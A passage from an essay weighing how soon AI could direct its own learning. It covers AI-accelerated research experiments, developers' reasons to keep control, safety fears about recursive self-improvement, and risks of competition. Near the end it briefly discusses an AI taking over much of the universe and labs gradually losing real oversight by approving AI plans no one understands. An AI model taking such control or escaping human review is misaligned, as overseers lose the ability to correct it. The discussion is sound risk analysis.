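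It also matters which kind of research AI speeds up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, and cites several researchers who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 human improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that each one per cent gain took an estimated 16 hours or so of work. Six AI models each started from an already optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. Most of the human time had gone into ideas that failed, so finding new methods takes much more work than the successful ideas alone would require.

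In a simpler test, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many of them, apparently with some success. The new model was much weaker than the one that built it. AI can therefore carry out many of the steps in AI development, but the test does not show that it can invent a method people don't already have.

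Cunningham and colleagues think agents may improve on benchmark problems but remain poor at breakthroughs, such as methods that let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. Self-education depends on this kind of breakthrough. But they also suggest that an agent pursuing better benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates a model's weights while it is in use, which would fill one of the gaps Karpathy described.

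AI can shorten the wait for new methods even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. If AI doubled the annual chance of finding each missing method from 10 to 20 per cent and then helped no further, the wait for three methods in sequence would fall from 27 years to 14. The finding that feedback is still below the threshold therefore counts against an imminent runaway process, but it gives little support to the claim that self-educating AI is distant. Stronger support would come from evidence that AI speeds up only routine improvements and leaves the search for new methods as slow as before.

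### Whether people would hand over the choice

Even if researchers had the necessary methods, they might decide not to build a system that sets its own direction. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that slow adoption or regulation may keep human researchers in their jobs even if AI can do their work at the same cost. An outside observer who saw people making the decisions could then wrongly conclude that AI was unable to make them.

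Developers have reasons to keep control over what an AI learns. They train assistants to do what users ask, and a customer who wants a tax return does not want an assistant that pursues another subject instead. A company gains a great deal from an AI that finds better ways to reach the company's goals, and much less from one that replaces those goals. The lack of self-directed systems therefore partly reflects what developers want to sell. It would be better evidence that developers cannot build such systems if they had seriously tried and failed.

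Fears about safety give some people another reason to stop this work. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calling fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He thinks companies are getting close to it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same reporters that efforts to have AI models improve AI systems had so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. People who share Aguirre's fears have reason to act before anyone knows whether he or Thickstun is right about the technology.

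If people do hold back, self-educating AI could stay distant for reasons unrelated to the limits of training. The argument's conclusion would then be true, but its premises would not explain why.

Competition may make restraint hard to maintain. In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety group, where participants tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. They were sceptical that it should, and their suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to a guarantee that the AI would not take over much of the universe with space probes. Some participants described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process but each company or country would rather start it than wait. Others disputed this. The dilemma would disappear, for example, if every developer believed that starting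 would be disastrous even for whoever went first, because each would then prefer to wait.

People could also lose the choice gradually, without deciding to give it up. Conitzer compares the problem to that of a judge who must decide whether to release someone on bail after an opaque program has labelled the person high-risk. The judge has the final say but may rarely go against the program. Similarly, a laboratory could keep formal control of its research but approve every plan its AI proposed, because nobody on the staff understood the plans well enough to object.
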